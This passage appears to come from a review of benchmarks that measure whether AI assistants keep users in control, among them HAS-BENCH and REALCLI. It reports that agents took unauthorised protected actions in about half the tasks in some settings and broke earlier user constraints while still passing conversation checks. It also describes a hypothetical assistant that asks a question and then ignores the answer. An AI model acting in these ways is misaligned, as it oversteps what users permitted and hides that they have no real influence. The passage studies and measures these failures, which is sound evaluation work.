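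Anthropic's models scored highest overall. They scored 59.5% on deferring important decisions, ahead of models from Google (42.5%), Meta (30.3%), OpenAI (26.1%) and xAI (17.8%). But they came last on avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%, while Meta's models scored 56.2%.

These two results may have the same cause. The messages about values use strange ones, such as a fondness for palindromes, to avoid political and moral disputes. An assistant loses points if it points out how much money the palindrome would cost, but the same habit of pushing back gains points when someone asks it to decide whether they should quit their job. xAI's models had the opposite profile, doing well on four behaviours that mostly involve following the user's wishes and worst on the two that most require resistance. The low score for Anthropic's models is therefore weak evidence that they would change anyone's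 deeper values.

Small changes in wording can also affect scores. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% on asking clarifying questions, but almost any addition to the message lowered its score, even a request to act as a helpful assistant.

Each test consists of one message and one reply in English, so the simulated user never goes on to answer a clarifying question, make a decision or learn from the reply. Sturgeon and colleagues present the scores as a diagnosis of assistants' behaviour and warn developers against trying to maximise them. They recommend tests with longer conversations, and trials that measure what happens to people.

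### Giving the simulated user something to do

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated user in its 397 tasks, which cover customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, as well as coding, research and bargaining. GPT-4.1 plays the user, who has private information and sometimes exclusive permissions. The user can clarify the request, give feedback on an intermediate result, or approve, stop and take over actions.

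The same assistant can work alone, as an equal partner or under the user's lead. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that designers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability, so evaluators should measure the two separately. Wu and colleagues vary the level of participation and record how the parties work together:

| Measure | What it records |
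|---|---|
| Clarification quality | Whether the assistant's questions are precise, necessary and not repeated |
| Feedback utilisation | Whether the user's feedback was usable and the assistant applied it |
| Control request justification | Whether requests for permission are timely and concern actions that need it |
| Initiative entropy | How evenly the parties share the initiative |
| Human intervention rate | The share of steps that the user takes |

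Feedback utilisation comes closest to measuring users' influence, because it measures whether their input changed what the assistant did next. The intervention rate doesn't measure this, since a user who types "yes" 50 times has a high rate but may have decided nothing.

Across five assistants, equal partnership raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 8.4 percentage points over full automation, though the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no gain. Wu and colleagues' main comparison measures how user participation affects task success. A test of disempowerment would instead measure how the assistant affects the user's ability to take part and decide.

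One experiment bears on the user's control over the assistant. It used 35 tasks in which the assistant needed the user's approval before a protected action, such as changing a booking. The assistant avoided unauthorised actions in 51% of tasks when the user could only answer questions, 54% when the user could only give feedback, and 100% when the user could approve or refuse actions. When the user could do all three, the rate was 97%, or one failure in 35.

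More human initiative helped on average, but not in every case. In coding, GPT-4.1 solved 39.1% of tasks alone, 52.2% as an equal partner, and 63.5% when the user volunteered information at a fixed point. Yet feedback utilisation fell from 0.20 to 0.16 between the last two settings. Across coding and research, the volunteered information led to success in 27 tasks that the equal partners had failed, but to failure in 13 that they had solved. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to input that came too early or distracted the assistant.

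### Why one joint score hides the fault

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a computer by typing commands. In one mode, the agent receives the complete instructions at the start. In the other, a simulated user gives them gradually, changes requirements, and creates situations in which the agent should ask a question or give a warning. For example, the user approves one dangerous operation, and the test checks whether the agent treats this as permission for the next one.

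The benchmark has 101 tasks and measures five dimensions of collaboration. *Steerability*, the dimension most closely related to the user's influence, covers whether the user can interrupt the agent, redirect it and rely on it to follow earlier constraints. None of the 33 combinations of model and agent software scored above 40% on steerability, although the best solved over 60% of the tasks.

Agents usually followed the latest request but often failed to follow earlier ones. They passed 98.8% of the checks on successive changes to the requirements, 54.4% of those on keeping earlier constraints, and 29.3% of those on conflicting instructions. When agents failed to keep a constraint, the finished work violated it in 91.3% of cases. In over half of the violations where Liu and colleagues could also check the conversation, the agent had passed every communication check.

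Liu and colleagues combine task success R and collaboration quality S into a joint score:

J = R × S.

They want to prevent a high success rate from making up for poor collaboration, and multiplication does that. It also hides which of the two went wrong. The following results come from the same agent software, Codex:

| Model | Task success | Collaboration | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 33.7% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
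| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.5% | 17.1% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved far more tasks and collaborated less well, but the joint scores are almost equal. A developer would need to fix different things in each. (The product for MiniMax M3 comes to 9.0%, slightly more than the published figure.)

In the extreme case of the building, multiplying the success rate by empowerment gives the Carrier a score of zero for a participant who wants A, because that participant has no control. The Idle assistant also scores zero for a participant who wants C, because that participant never succeeds.

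Comparing J with a success rate also overstates how much success falls. Liu and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 Sol's result as a drop of 50 points, from 58.5% success when working alone to a joint score of 8.5%. Its success rate fell by only nine points, to 49.5%. The other 41 points come from multiplying by S, which lowers the score of any agent that doesn't collaborate perfectly.

S is a coarse measure. An agent gets credit for a type of situation only if it handles at least 75% of the relevant cases without any fault. An agent that did this in 74% of the cases of every type would score 0%, while one that did it in 76% would score 100%. The pass rates for individual situations are more informative than S.

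### What a checklist and a replay can each detect

Suppose an assistant asks "Which room would you like?", thanks the participant for answering, and then takes them to room A regardless of the answer. The participant has 0 bits of influence over the room, which an experimenter could discover by replaying the conversation with four different answers. Someone grading a single conversation might still award full marks for clarification and courtesy.

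A silent Opener would have the opposite result. The participant has 2 bits of influence, but the assistant would probably do badly on a checklist because it doesn't ask or explain anything.

Liu and colleagues reduce the first problem by examining the computer as well as the conversation. A third of their checklist items use evidence such as the agent's files, which overrides the agent's claims. But a single run can't show whether the agent would have delivered the same result after a different request.

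To measure the user's influence over the result, the experimenter has to replay the run with other requests, chosen at random. They only need to sort the results by a feature that matters to the user, not list every possible text. Suppose the user asks for one of four file formats. If the agent delivers the requested one 70% of the time and otherwise one of the other three at random, the user has 0.64 bits of influence over the format, out of a possible 2. None of the tests in this section reports such a figure.

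A checklist can detect failures that replays miss. A user who falsely believes that a file is worthless may have complete influence over whether the agent deletes it. A replay would show that the agent obeys, but a checklist can record that it should have warned the user first. A checklist can also penalise an agent for revealing a password, even though this might not affect the user's influence over the task. Using both methods on the same runs would show when an assistant does well on the checklist but gives the user little influence over the outcome.

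### How far simulated users resemble people

Language models trained to be helpful may be too agreeable to simulate users well. If a simulated user approves every request, the test can't detect a loss of effective empowerment, just as it can't with the participant who always presses A.

Liu and colleagues use a script to keep their simulated user, played by GLM-5.3, from approving technical choices that the script doesn't mention, hinting at the behaviour being tested or inventing new tasks. An audit found no harmful departure from these rules in 98% of the runs it covered. This shows that the simulated user kept to its role, but not that it behaves like real users, who approve things they haven't thought about and often give hints.

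Simulated users may also be too much alike. If an experimenter runs the same model with the same instructions 500 times, the result is closer to 500 conversations with one participant than to one conversation with each of 500 people. The usual error bars then measure how much that participant varies, not how much people differ.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of the simulated user's manner by giving it three personalities in each field while keeping the task, permissions and private information the same. In bargaining, the share of successful tasks varied by 63 percentage points between personalities but only 33 between the five assistants in the main comparison, so the choice of simulated user can matter more than the choice of assistant. The variation between personalities was 33 points in research and 22 in coding, but under 7 in the three kinds of customer service.

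A simulated user also has nothing at stake. It doesn't lose its work if the agent deletes a file, and it has no reason to check more carefully when a mistake would be serious. It can produce a sentence about feeling powerless, but that is not evidence of how a person in the same position would feel, so tests of perceived control still need human participants.

Using one model in several roles adds a further risk. In Wu and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4.1 was the user, the judge and one of the five assistants. As the user, it may understand its own writing unusually well, and as the judge, it may grade that writing generously. Wu and colleagues repeated part of the study with three other models as the user, which helps check for the first problem but not for generous grading.

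Ellis and colleagues' method did well with both simulated and real programmers. But these results don't directly test the simulation, because the two experiments used different thresholds and comparisons. With the threshold chosen for people, the assistant kept writing until the text was far less predictable than in the simulated test.

A direct test would show real and simulated programmers the same suggestions from the same saved states, then compare how often each group accepted them, what they typed next and which bugs they missed. Some suggestions should look right but contain an obvious mistake. If real programmers accept 8% of the suggestions and simulated ones accept half, the simulation will underestimate how much people decide for themselves. Matching acceptance rates could still hide a problem if the two groups accept different suggestions.
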